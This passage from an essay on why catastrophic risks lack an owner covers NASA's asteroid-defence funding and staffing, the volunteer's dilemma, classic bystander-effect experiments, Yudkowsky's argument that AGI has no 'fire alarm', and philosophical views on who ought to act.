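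Congress was arguably right not to pay. In an article from 2005, the year Congress passed the act, Morrison estimated that hunting for smaller asteroids would take at least ten times as much money as hunting for large ones, to deal with a risk at least ten times smaller. On those figures, each dollar would do about a hundredth as much good. NASA also dealt with the asteroids that could kill a billion people before those that could kill a million, partly because big asteroids are easier to see. This suggests that numbness to large numbers can't be the full explanation. Congress might reasonably have declined to pass the act because of the cost. Setting a deadline and then not funding the work is harder to defend, because anyone reading the statute would have assumed that someone was on schedule to do it.

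Funding increased after 2010, but Dreier, then in charge of space policy at the advocacy group The Planetary Society, doubts that new arguments about impacts were a major cause. People already knew in 2005 that a large impact would be bad. A 2010 National Research Council report helped, but the two big increases that followed both coincided with plans to send astronauts to an asteroid, and NASA had to find a suitable one first. Members of Congress later took an interest in a deflection test. Dreier thinks this was probably because a laboratory in Maryland was running out of planetary missions to manage.

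| Fiscal year | NASA's planetary defence budget | What was going on |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Searches with telescopes on the ground |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | Plans for astronauts to visit an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | A plan to tow a small asteroid to the Moon |
| 2016 | $50 million | NASA opens a coordination office |
| 2019 | $157 million | Work on a deflection test |
| 2023 | $135.5 million | Work on a space telescope to find asteroids |

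According to Dreier, the White House had settled on the $40 million request behind the 2014 increase before the Chelyabinsk explosion. In February 2013 an object about 18 metres wide exploded above that Russian city and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. They are the closest thing to real victims that the subject has had, and The Space Review credits the explosion with a temporary rise in NASA's funding. If Dreier has the dates right, the astronauts did more to advance the search than the injuries at Chelyabinsk did.

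This is a precarious way to fund protection against a disaster, because the plan to tow an asteroid could fail or lose support, as it eventually did, while the number of asteroids heading for the Earth stayed the same. The NASA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, found a similar weakness in the funding of the space telescope NEO Surveyor. The telescope should find many of the dark asteroids that telescopes on the ground miss, because it will detect their heat. The project needed $174.2 million in 2023 and received $90 million. Funding constraints delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and helped raise the estimated cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The survey should then take ten to twelve years, so NASA might meet the 2005 act's requirement by about 2040, some twenty years late.

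The auditors' latest figures, from May 2025, also show a large drop in planetary defence funding after fiscal 2027, with no new missions planned after the telescope. The part of the budget that pays for observations was $41 million in 2025, about the same as in 2014 without adjusting for inflation. Most of the budget's growth between those years went into spacecraft.

### Who would stop an asteroid

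Finding an asteroid is only useful if somebody then acts. In March 2006, Astronomy's *Who's responsible for protecting the planet?* answered "no one". It explained that NASA only had to catalogue the large objects, and that no agency had, or wanted, a duty even to issue a warning. The article was slightly out of date, since the act passed a few weeks earlier had extended the search and declared that NASA should use its skills to provide "warning and mitigation". But nobody had worked out what mitigation would involve or who would order it. Morrison reported that astronomers sometimes asked each other whom to call if they found an asteroid on a collision course.

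Agencies are understandably reluctant to take responsibility for deflecting asteroids, because they would be accepting a very small chance of very heavy blame. With decades of warning, a spacecraft only has to change an asteroid's arrival time by minutes to make it miss. But a gentle push moves the point of impact gradually across the Earth's surface before moving it off the edge. Morrison pointed out that an asteroid heading for one country might for a while be heading for three others, and if the spacecraft failed halfway, the asteroid would hit people who had been in no danger. The Space Review adds that international law doesn't settle who would be liable.

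Congress tried twice to get an agency put in charge. In section 804 of the *NASA Authorization Act of 2008*, it gave the White House science office two years to recommend an agency or agencies to protect the country from an approaching object and to carry out a deflection. On 11 October 2010, in a provision titled *Near-Earth object survey and policy with respect to threats posed* (2010), Congress told the office to assign the responsibility for protecting the country, rather than just recommend who should have it.

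Holdren replied for the White House on 15 October, four days after the second law, in a ten-page letter to Congress that settled a good deal. NASA would tell the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) about any impending impact, FEMA would warn state and local officials, and the State Department would tell other countries. Scientific American's *NASA to lead global asteroid response* treated this as a new defence role for NASA, and the former astronaut Rusty Schweickart, a long-standing campaigner on asteroids, called it "a major step forward".

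But Holdren's letter left out the hardest part, which was who would be in charge of deflecting or destroying an asteroid. *White House Specifies Agency Responsibilities for NEO Threats* noted the omission on a space policy website at the time. Holdren said that the government's assessment of the options was at an early stage, and he asked NASA to lead further study. In 2013 he told the House committee that the administration was committed to exploring and developing deflection techniques, but again he named no agency that would have to use them. About a year later, an article in The Space Review still called for the next national policy to designate a lead agency.

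So the claim that no one was responsible is true of deflecting an asteroid, but not of issuing warnings. Holdren had a reasonable excuse for not assigning deflection, because it is awkward to make an agency responsible for using a technique that doesn't exist yet. But an agency that knew it would have to deflect an asteroid would have had a strong reason to develop a technique.

Even the duty to warn took years to become a procedure. The auditors found that in 2014 NASA still had no official notification process, and it issued its policy directive on the subject in 2017. The directive requires a warning whenever an object more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. When the estimated chance for an asteroid named 2024 YR4 passed 1% in January 2025, the directive specified whom NASA had to notify, which answered Morrison's question about whom to call. Further observations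 the next month reduced the chance to almost zero.

Deflection has progressed too. In September 2022 a NASA spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and changed its orbit, the first demonstration that people could move an asteroid. In 2023 a national strategy divided the work of planetary defence among 17 federal departments, agencies and offices, with NASA in the lead, and gave five of them a part in developing deflection missions. NASA comes closest to being responsible for the whole problem, but the strategy, as the auditors describe it, doesn't name one body that must launch a deflection mission when one is needed. When the auditors asked about NASA's own plan, some of its offices didn't know they had been given a role or who on their staff was responsible for it.

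### The one-person office

By 2014 Congress had provided a law and a budget for asteroids, but hardly any staff. An audit published by the NASA Office of Inspector General on 15 September of that year found that the budget had grown from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million, but the programme had only one employee at headquarters. In 2013 he had overseen 64 grants, contracts and other awards. He chose the people who reviewed the proposals, recommended which to fund, and then monitored the results. He said nobody had ever overruled his recommendations. The auditors found no fraud, but they objected to one person having so many roles in spending public money.

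The auditors recommended a proper programme, and NASA officials used this recommendation to justify setting up the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. When the auditors published a second report on the subject on 24 June 2025, the office had one full-time civil servant.

NASA's planetary defense office did grow between 2014 and 2025. From 2016 it had seven or eight people, most of them part-time, who on average did the work of four or five full-time staff. In its summary, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* says that the office "returned" to one full-time employee when its first head retired in 2025. That figure also excludes the people NASA pays elsewhere. In 2014 there were six at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and six more at the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which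 collects asteroid observations from around the world. Still, an office with a budget of over $100 million and 42 tasks under NASA's strategy could lose most of its full-time leadership when one person retired.

The auditors trace this partly to where NASA put the office. It belongs to the part of the agency that explores the solar system, where scientists compete for money to answer questions about planets. Looking for dangerous asteroids is closer to a public service like weather forecasting, and it has often lost out to missions such as the Mars rovers. NASA's policy office drafted a study of the problem in July 2023 but never released it, expecting resistance from the agency's leadership. The planetary defence office proposed its own reorganisation two months later. By January 2025 nobody had acted on that either, and in March NASA announced it was closing the policy office.

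On the four-part test of ownership, NASA does best on duty, at least for the search. It has had the means only at times. It is also mildly accountable for failure, since a 2022 law requires it to report to Congress every year until it has found 90% of the 140-metre objects. Congress can hold NASA to this target only because it is a number. A similar target would be much harder to write for AI alignment, because nobody has a reliable way to measure how much of the problem is left.

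### How much of the search is left

Estimates of the share of asteroids 140 metres and larger that NASA has found are uncertain. In 2014 the auditors put it at about 10%, but in 2025 they put the figure for September 2014 at 24%. Their 2025 estimate for April of that year was 45%, and Dreier gives 40% for January 2019.

The two figures for 2014 presumably describe almost the same catalogue of asteroids but are most likely based on different estimates of how many exist. Astronomers estimate the total from the part of the sky they have searched. Morrison describes one way to check the result for large asteroids. If nine out of ten that a telescope picks up are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 90% complete. That figure will be too optimistic if the missing asteroids are unusually dark or have orbits that keep them out of sight.

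Estimates of how many asteroids there are can change a lot as a survey goes on. France estimated in 2000 that there were about 2,000 near-Earth objects over a kilometre wide. Morrison's figure in 2005 was 1,100. In 2006 Astronomy reported that the search had found over 800, or about 75%, which implies a total of roughly 1,070. By July 2014 the auditors counted 862 and called that about 95%, which implies roughly 910. Between 2006 and 2014, the share found rose by 20 percentage points, while the catalogue grew by about 60 asteroids. Most of that increase in the share came from the lower estimate of the total.

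The 10% and 24% figures for 2014 can both have been fair estimates only if the earlier estimate of the total was more than twice the later one. Sizes are uncertain too. In visible light a small bright asteroid can look just like a large dark one, so astronomers may not be sure which objects count as 140 metres wide. NEO Surveyor should help, because it detects heat, which gives a better idea of size. Until then the 45% could easily change again without anyone finding or losing an asteroid. The number of known near-Earth objects of all sizes is firmer, and rose from about 11,000 in 2014 to more than 38,000 in 2025.

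### Other catastrophic risks

The United States has been unusually generous in supporting work on asteroids, but other governments did little in the early years. A British task force made 14 recommendations in 2000, and according to Morrison the government had fully carried out only one of them, a centre to inform the public. Two international groups, both endorsed by the United Nations, now share asteroid observations and discuss possible space missions. They can issue warnings and make recommendations, but a national space agency would have to provide the spacecraft.

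In their 2020 report *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes surveyed international arrangements for a range of global catastrophic risks. They found clusters of dedicated rules and bodies for nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, and chemical and biological weapons, though they often doubted that these worked well. They found mostly gaps for asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and catastrophic uses of AI.

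This is roughly what one would expect if governments create mandates after harm has occurred. Nuclear weapons, epidemics and poison gas had all killed large numbers of people before governments built institutions to deal with them, whereas nobody alive remembers a catastrophic asteroid impact or a super-eruption. The pattern isn't perfect, because Kemp and Rhodes also found gaps in governance across much of ecological collapse, which is already doing damage. Their doubts about the better-covered risks also suggest that a risk can have a treaty without anyone being responsible for it.

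For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2022), Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams interviewed people involved in governing emerging technologies, including civil servants from the British government, the U.S. Congress, the European Commission and the United Nations, as well as people from civil society groups and companies. They sorted the responses into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside of government. They concluded that it is useful to treat the governance of global catastrophic risks as a single challenge, and that reforms below the national level are worthwhile.

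An office responsible for catastrophic risks in general might have helped with asteroids in the 1980s, when the subject was too odd for any existing agency to want. The interviews are weaker evidence of how officials would receive such an office. The interviewees already worked on new technologies in a few large institutions, so their answers can't show how common scepticism about catastrophic risk is among officials who have never had to think about it.

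## Why people who see a risk leave it to someone else

Officials can overlook a new risk because nobody has told them to deal with it, but many other people who know about the risk also wait. Anyone who read Norbert Wiener on machines in 1960, or Luis Alvarez on the extinction of the dinosaurs in 1980, was free to start working on the danger, but almost no one did. Some no doubt thought it remote or imaginary. But people also hold back from dangers they believe in because they expect someone else to act, and they can fail to believe in a danger because everyone around them looks calm. Psychologists and economists have studied both mechanisms, mostly in emergencies that last a few minutes.

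### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose a tree has fallen across a country road at night, and ten drivers have each steered round it. Any of them could get it removed with one call to the council, and they all want it gone before they drive home. But each would rather someone else spent twenty minutes on hold, and if they all leave it to each other, the tree stays where it is.

*Let George Do It*, a paper on situations like this, describes two opposing effects of group size. One person's effort can benefit a whole group, however large, which should give large groups an advantage. But each member of a larger group also has more people to leave the job to. The economist Mancur Olson concluded in 1965 that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of providing what its members all want.

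The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled the problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of N players decides whether to volunteer without knowing what the others will do. If at least one volunteers, every player receives a benefit U. Each volunteer loses an amount K, which is smaller than U. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything.

In this game, a player does best to volunteer if nobody else will, and to abstain otherwise. So the group does well if exactly one player volunteers and everybody knows who it is. That player gets U − K instead of nothing, the others get U, and nobody has a reason to change. But there are N such arrangements, one for each player, and strangers in identical positions have no way of choosing between them. That leaves each player to volunteer with some probability.

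The probability comes from comparing the two choices. Let q be the chance that any one player abstains.

- A player who volunteers gets U − K for certain.
- A player who abstains gets U unless all N − 1 of the others abstain too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). On average that is worth U × (1 − q^(N−1)).

A player will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to him, because otherwise he would choose the better one. Setting their values equal gives q^(N−1) = K/U, so each player abstains with probability q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)). All N players abstain with probability q^N, which is (K/U)^(N/(N−1)).

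If volunteering costs a quarter of what each player stands to gain, K/U is 0.25 and the results are:

| Players | Chance that a given player acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | just under 25% |

A driver alone on the road would always call. As the number of drivers grows, the chance that nobody calls rises towards a limit of K/U, which is 25% here. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the game to passers-by who could rescue an injured person during an evacuation, and shows the same levelling-off.

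The average number of volunteers falls only slightly as the group grows, from 1.5 in a pair to about 1.4 in a group of a hundred. But the hundred drivers can't coordinate, so on some nights three of them ring the council and on others nobody does. Since calling and leaving it to someone else are worth the same, each driver averages U − K, which is what he would get by always calling, so he gains nothing from the presence of the other ninety-nine.

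### Where the game fits badly

The formula is reassuring about catastrophes only if one volunteer is sure to succeed. In that case, if U is your life and K is a change of career, K/U might be 1%, and the chance that nobody acts never exceeds 1%. Suppose instead that a whole career spent on the problem lowers the chance of dying in the catastrophe by one in a million. The benefit to the volunteer is then a millionth of U, far less than K, and a selfish person wouldn't do the work even if no one else could. So people who take on such risks must care about more than their own survival, or else like the work.

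Many risks also take more than one volunteer to prevent. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a version of the game in which the group is safe only if a minimum number of people act, and volunteers make a sacrifice whether or not enough others join them. When one volunteer is enough and nobody is acting, every member has a reason to start. When it takes two or more, a lone volunteer makes the sacrifice and the harm happens anyway, so the whole group can go on doing nothing while each member makes a sensible choice given what the rest are doing. AI alignment looks more like this second case, so the first person to take it up needed some reason to think that others would follow.

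Real people, unlike Diekmann's players, don't all face the same cost. Switching to a neglected problem might mean a few awkward conversations for a researcher with a secure job and the right training, but years of study for someone else. Unequal costs can help. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) compared laboratory groups whose members had equal or unequal costs of punishing someone who broke a norm. According to the title, the unequal groups overcame the problem, presumably because everyone could see who had the lowest cost. Nobody can see this if the costs are private. A worried researcher in 2000 couldn't easily have known whether somebody better placed was about to start.

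The game also takes for granted that everyone agrees about the danger. If only one driver in ten thinks the tree is a hazard, the real group is much smaller than it looks, and the few who do think so ought to be more willing to call, provided they know how few they are. (Disagreement can also produce the opposite trouble, in which too many people act on their own judgement.)

### What happens in the laboratory

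In theory, as the group playing this game grows, each member becomes less likely to act, and the group as a whole becomes less likely to get what it wants. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second.

In the laboratory test in Campos-Mercade (2021), *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, people in need were more likely to get help from larger groups, and got it sooner. The volunteer's dilemma game predicts the opposite. According to the paper, the game is still a sensible model of helping, but only if it is extended to include both altruistic and selfish bystanders.

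Suppose one person in ten will help whatever anyone else does. A pair then has a 19% chance of including such a person, a group of ten has a 65% chance, and a group of thirty has a 96% chance. A big enough group will therefore very likely include someone who helps, even though the selfish majority may all leave it to someone else.

This is a serious objection to using the volunteer's dilemma to explain why a risk has no owner. So many people have heard of most of the risks in this report that a few will probably act regardless. The objection is much weaker where the job needs several hundred people and a budget, because the altruists then have to find each other and persuade some of the rest to help.

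### The seizure over the intercom

A 1964 murder prompted the best-known experiments on the subject. A man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death outside her apartment building in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing. The report was wrong, but it started a public argument about how city life had made people indifferent. Two psychologists, John Darley and Bibb Latané, suspected instead that having many witnesses made each one less likely to help.

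Darley and Latané recruited New York University students for what they said was a discussion of personal problems at college (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968). Each student sat alone in a small room and spoke over an intercom, supposedly to avoid embarrassment, and the experimenter said he would not be listening. All the other voices were recordings. One speaker said he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked, said he was going to die and went quiet. His microphone cut out 125 seconds into that turn.

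Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what the others were doing. The experimenters varied how many others there seemed to be and timed how long the student took to leave the room. An assistant was sitting at the end of the corridor. The experimenters stopped the experiment after six minutes.

| Other bystanders, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the fit ended | Time to respond | Chance of help from a real group this size |
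|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column shows the chance that at least one member of a group would have responded, calculated with Darley and Latané's formula. By the end of the seizure, the larger number of bystanders almost exactly made up for each one being less likely to respond, but early on it didn't. After 45 seconds, a victim with one bystander had about a 50% chance of having received help, while a victim with five had none. All the students who thought they were alone eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought there were four others. Everyone who reported it did so within three minutes.

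The figures also provide a rough test of the volunteer's dilemma. With two bystanders, 38% failed to act, which in the game means that K/U is 0.38. The game then predicts that 21% of people in a group of five will act, or about three of the 13 students, and four did. That is close, but 13 students are too few for a strong test.

The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. It seemed to Darley and Latané that these students were still deciding whether to help. They felt guilty about leaving him, but they were also afraid of overreacting and ruining the experiment. Personality measures, including alienation and acceptance of social responsibility, did not predict who would help. The students who knew about other bystanders said this had not affected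 what they did.

That last result is a reason to be careful with people's own explanations of why they aren't working on a danger. Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less bound to act when others could, doesn't seem to come with any distinct feeling.

### Smoke under the door

In the seizure study, each student could only guess what the others were doing. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968) reports another experiment by the same two psychologists, in which people could see each other. Students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to enter the room. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When three ordinary students sat together, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%), and the other groups stayed even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke,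 10% of the students reported it.

If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored each other, at least one would report it 98% of the time. The actual figure was 38%, a far bigger drop than any in the seizure study, where the victim's overall chance of getting help by the end of the fit barely changed.

The likely reason is that the students in the smoky room could see each other's faces. Someone who isn't sure whether smoke is dangerous checks how the others are reacting, while trying not to look alarmed himself. Because everyone does this, they all see calm people and take the calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Bystander Apathy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it and diffusion of responsibility as the two main causes of the bystander effect. A textbook chapter by Barleben and O'Mahony, *Bystander Effect*,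 also separates diffusion of responsibility from social inhibition.

The smoke experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two mistakes, since a student sitting with two others could also leave the report to them. But the mistakes need different remedies. A driver who leaves the call to someone else already knows there is a tree in the road, so telling him again won't help, though telling him that nobody has called might. A student who has decided from his neighbours' faces that the smoke is steam needs better evidence about the smoke, or a neighbour who looks worried.

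### No fire alarm for AI

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, applies the smoke experiment to AI. He observes that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false, yet people who sit through smoke will leave when an alarm rings. He concludes that the main function of an alarm is to make leaving socially acceptable. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. On this view, people in the smoky room mistake their fear of embarrassment for doubt about the fire.

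Some AI researchers in 2017 said that it was too early to work on alignment because artificial general intelligence was decades away. Yudkowsky replied that this amounts to waiting for an event that will tell everyone it is time to begin, and that no such event is coming. He gives several arguments, of which these are the main ones:

- Inventions can look far off until just before they arrive, even to the inventors. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he supervised one.
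- The people who know most set the pace of a field. A researcher with average knowledge who can't see how to build something has learned little about whether a leading project can.
- Researchers judge the distance by how hard their work feels. But the people at the frontier will always be doing something difficult, however close they are.
- Every milestone is open to argument afterwards. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier than they had thought.

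He also describes a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then getting 50% to 60%. Within months somebody had reached about 70%, which did not refute the prediction but must have made it look less safe.

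The survey evidence in Yudkowsky's essay is weaker than it looks. In a poll of 352 machine-learning researchers, those asked when machines would be able to do every occupation gave a typical forecast of 121 years, while those asked about every task said 44, although the questions mean nearly the same thing. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that the respondents had no real estimate. But as readers pointed out in the comments, the first group had just been asked about several individual occupations, including one they expected machines to take over especially late. People who want to be consistent will then give an even later date for all occupations. The gap still suggests that the respondents hadn't thought very hard about the question beforehand.

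What has happened to the proposed milestones mostly supports him. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats that people had once suggested as signs that general AI was imminent, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, making art and driving cars. AI systems have since managed all of these, without most people concluding that general AI was imminent. (Those people weren't necessarily wrong. A test can be a bad alarm because it goes off too early.)

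Yudkowsky's conclusion that there will never be a fire alarm is too strong, though. One reader of the essay observed that people obey fire alarms partly because they practised in school, and suggested that some fairly arbitrary advance in AI could work as a signal if people had practised responding to it. NASA's rule on when to issue an asteroid warning works this way. When the asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the threshold, nobody had to risk looking silly by speaking first. The rule needs a probability that astronomers can calculate and broadly accept. Nobody has one for AI, which makes an alarm harder to build but not necessarily impossible.

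Common knowledge isn't always necessary for action either. Congress acted on CFCs based on a theory, and the European Union placed its first partial duties on AI developers without agreement that general AI was close.

Another reader, who thought general AI was further away than Yudkowsky did, said she worked on applications of AI rather than safety mainly because it was the job she could do. Her reason involves neither embarrassment nor reliance on others. Probably many people leave risks alone for similarly ordinary reasons, which experiments with smoke and intercoms are not designed to detect.

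### How often bystanders help

Many studies have followed these experiments since the 1960s, and they suggest that the bystander effect is real but more limited than it first appeared. *The bystander-effect* (2011), a meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, other people's presence made a person less likely to help by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect by the standards of psychology. The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, when an attacker was present and when the bystanders knew each other. Fischer and colleagues favour the explanation that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, though other bystanders can also help in a fight.

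For *Would I be helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa to see whether anybody would help the victim. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and usually several did. Someone was more likely to step in when more bystanders were present. The researchers counted fairly mild acts, such as a calming gesture, as well as pulling people apart. Even so, their findings are very different from the popular story of Kitty Genovese, and they agree with the laboratory experiments in which larger groups did better.

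Bystanders seem to respond differently to thefts than to fights. *Bystanders Intervention in Crime* (Vandijk, Roell and Steinmetz, 1983) reports that few bystanders intervened or called the police during 100 bicycle thefts staged in and around The Hague. A theft can be harder to recognize than a fight, because a man forcing a bicycle lock may have lost his key. The researchers, who also interviewed 729 residents, still thought people might be more willing to step in than others had assumed.

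So the most encouraging evidence comes from obvious emergencies. A risk with no one in charge is usually more ambiguous, like the bicycle theft or smoke that might be steam. Many intelligent people dismiss it, it has no victim yet, and anyone who raises the alarm may look ridiculous for decades. The "giggle factor" that kept American agencies from working on asteroid risk is much the same embarrassment Yudkowsky saw in the smoky room.

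### From minutes to decades

We can't estimate from the percentages above how likely anyone is to take responsibility for a slow risk, because no one has run an experiment in which randomly chosen groups of people watch a danger build over thirty years. Clearly, only some features of the experiments apply to slow risks.

The biggest difference between the experiment and an unowned risk is that the students had someone to report to, an assistant at the end of the corridor. Darley and Latané distinguish direct intervention, such as pulling someone out of the water, from reporting an emergency to somebody qualified to handle it. Their students only had to report. The experimenter told them everything was under control, and they accepted this with obvious relief. A person who notices an unowned risk may have nobody to report it to. They then have to deal with the problem themselves, or spend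 years trying to get a post created for someone else to handle it. This is much harder than leaving a room, and it probably stops many people who would gladly have made a telephone call.

Time ought to make diffusion of responsibility easier to overcome. The students had a couple of minutes and couldn't talk to each other, whereas people who worry about AI have had decades and can find out how many others are working on it. The For Our Posterity essay tried to correct the assumption that someone must be handling the problem by counting alignment researchers. But those who feel sure that clever people are already working on it have little reason to check. Even well-informed people can make this mistake. Wei Dai, who took part in early online discussions of AI risk, has described leaving AI safety to others.

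Time does less to reduce pluralistic ignorance. Smoke thickens until even a room of calm people should notice it, but an expert can look at his colleagues every year of his career and find them unworried. He may even take each calm year as further evidence that there is little to worry about. Counting the people working on the problem won't correct this, because he might reasonably conclude from a low number that there isn't much of a problem.

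### Watching a stranger's radio

Asking people to keep watch can make them far more likely to step in. In the summer of 1972, the psychologist Thomas Moriarty's team staged thefts at Jones Beach in New York. A researcher put down a blanket and a portable radio near a stranger and walked away a few minutes later. Another researcher then took the radio. According to Posner (2020), writing in a student newspaper, four of 20 onlookers intervened when nobody had spoken to them first, compared with 19 of 20 when the radio's owner had asked them to keep an eye on things.

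The person on the next blanket had the same view of the same thief both times. The request took a few seconds and offered no payment or training. Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, repeated the experiment with a suitcase in New York cafeterias, and again those who had agreed to watch were more likely to stop the theft. In a later series of staged thefts, Austin (1979), in *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, found in a pretest that without a prior promise people did not intervene at all. (The later experiments in that series add that people intervened at a high rate when the victim stood to lose a lot.)

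In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the request selects one of the arrangements in which a single known person acts. One of the people who could have acted is now expected to. The request also creates a duty, the first part of the four-part test of ownership. Here that duty was the main reason the sunbather acted, and none of the other three parts was present. The sunbather had no special powers and, for failing to act, would have had to answer only to an annoyed stranger.

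Moriarty also found that people who had agreed to watch the radio were more likely to notice the theft. Agreeing to take responsibility helps people notice a problem and makes them less reluctant to act on it. A sunbather who hasn't promised anything can see a man pick up a radio and never wonder whose it is. The early British factory inspectors were in a similar position, because counting asbestos deaths wasn't their job.

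The 95% rate probably wouldn't hold for larger requests. Almost anyone will agree to glance at a radio for ten minutes, perhaps without thinking about what they would do if a thief came, but someone asked to spend ten years on AI alignment will think about what they are agreeing to. The experiment also depends on the radio having an owner who asks somebody to watch it. When a risk has no owner, there may be nobody to do the asking.

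### Taking charge at work

Some people act without being asked. Management researchers have studied office employees who try to improve how things are done although it isn't their job. Morrison and Phelps (1999), in *Taking charge at work*, called this "taking charge" and collected data on 275 white-collar employees from different organisations. Co-workers rated how much each person took charge, which was sensible because most people would probably rate themselves highly.

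Employees took charge more if they felt responsible for bringing about change, if they were confident in their abilities, and if they thought top management was open to suggestions. According to a blogger's summary of the paper, also called *Taking charge at work* (2012), taking charge was unrelated to the norms of the employee's group or to the power that comes from being an expert. The lack of a link with expert power is a little surprising, since the person who knows most might be expected to step forward. The Darley and Latané experiment had a faintly similar result. Students reported the seizure just as fast when they believed the other listener had worked in an emergency ward, so they weren't leaving it to the expert either.

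Later studies broadly agree that something like conscience is involved in taking charge. Moon, Kamdar and colleagues found in two samples, using ratings from co-workers and supervisors, that people with a stronger sense of duty took charge more. *Extra‐role behaviors challenging the status‐quo*, a study of 211 employees, found that a general readiness to trust others also predicted taking charge, as did how their direct manager monitored results.

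These are all correlations. Feeling responsible may lead people to take charge, but people may just as easily come to feel responsible for a problem after spending a year trying to fix it. People also become more confident when their suggestions have worked, and managers may be more open with employees who have good ideas. So the research doesn't show that a company could produce volunteers by telling everyone to feel responsible. The seizure experiment is a reason to doubt it, because acceptance of social responsibility did not predict who would help.

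An employee who wants to change something at work has a great advantage, because managers who like the proposal can provide time and money and tell other people to cooperate. A programmer in 2000 who felt responsible for AI alignment and was confident that he could contribute might have got nowhere even with a receptive manager, because the manager would have had no more reason than anyone else to think the problem belonged to the company.

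## Who ought to act when nobody has been assigned

A manager in 2000 who turned away a programmer worried about AI alignment could fairly have asked why it was his company's problem rather than somebody else's. Psychologists can tell us who tends to step forward, and Miller argues that it is wrong to leave such a post empty, but we can't conclude from either who should fill it.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide who should act, and in easy cases they all lead to the same person. If a man knocks a child into a river and nobody else is around, he has to get her out. The choice is harder if he can't swim and the only other people on the bank are her uncle, who swims badly, and a stranger who swims very well. The man caused the danger, the uncle has the closest tie to the child, and the stranger is most likely to save her.

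### Cause, ability and dependence

The obvious candidate is whoever caused the problem. Environmental lawyers call this the polluter-pays principle. Miller argues that it discourages people from polluting and treats them as agents who answer for the harm they do, just as they can claim credit for the good. He thinks it can apply to groups too, because someone who deserves a share of what a team produces should also bear a share of the costs the team imposes on outsiders. With climate change, though, he points out that most of the people responsible for the older emissions are dead, so their descendants would have to pay.

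The principle that whoever causes harm should pay for it is hard to apply to new risks. Nobody causes asteroids, so on this principle alone nobody would have to look for them. Where people are creating the danger, as with AI, they may not have harmed anyone yet, so there is no damage to pay for. The principle has to become something like a duty not to expose others to a danger without keeping it under control. That duty is hard to object to, but it doesn't help much if the people creating the danger don't know how to control it.

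Another answer is that whoever is most able to help should do so. As *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) puts the idea, the greater someone's capacity, the stronger their obligation. This makes sense at the river, where the child needs someone who can swim more than someone who is to blame. Miller objects that "capacity" combines how effective someone would be with how much of a burden helping would be for them. The best swimmer on the bank may be terrified of deep water, while someone slightly slower would hardly mind going in. The principle is also hard on capable people if others are careless. A strong swimmer who lives by the river could spend his life pulling out children whom other people have knocked in, and his neighbours would have a good reason not to learn to swim, since they would then be obliged to help too.

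When a problem is neglected, it may not even be clear who is capable of working on it. In 2000, nobody was good at AI alignment. At most, some mathematicians and programmers could have become good at it, but there were many thousands of them and no obvious reason to pick one over another.

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin considers the strong duties that nearly everyone accepts towards family, friends and clients. The traditional explanation is that we took these duties on, for instance by promise or contract. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, an article from the same year, Goodin argues that these duties come from the other person's vulnerability to what we do. If so, we also have duties to the many strangers who are vulnerable to our choices.

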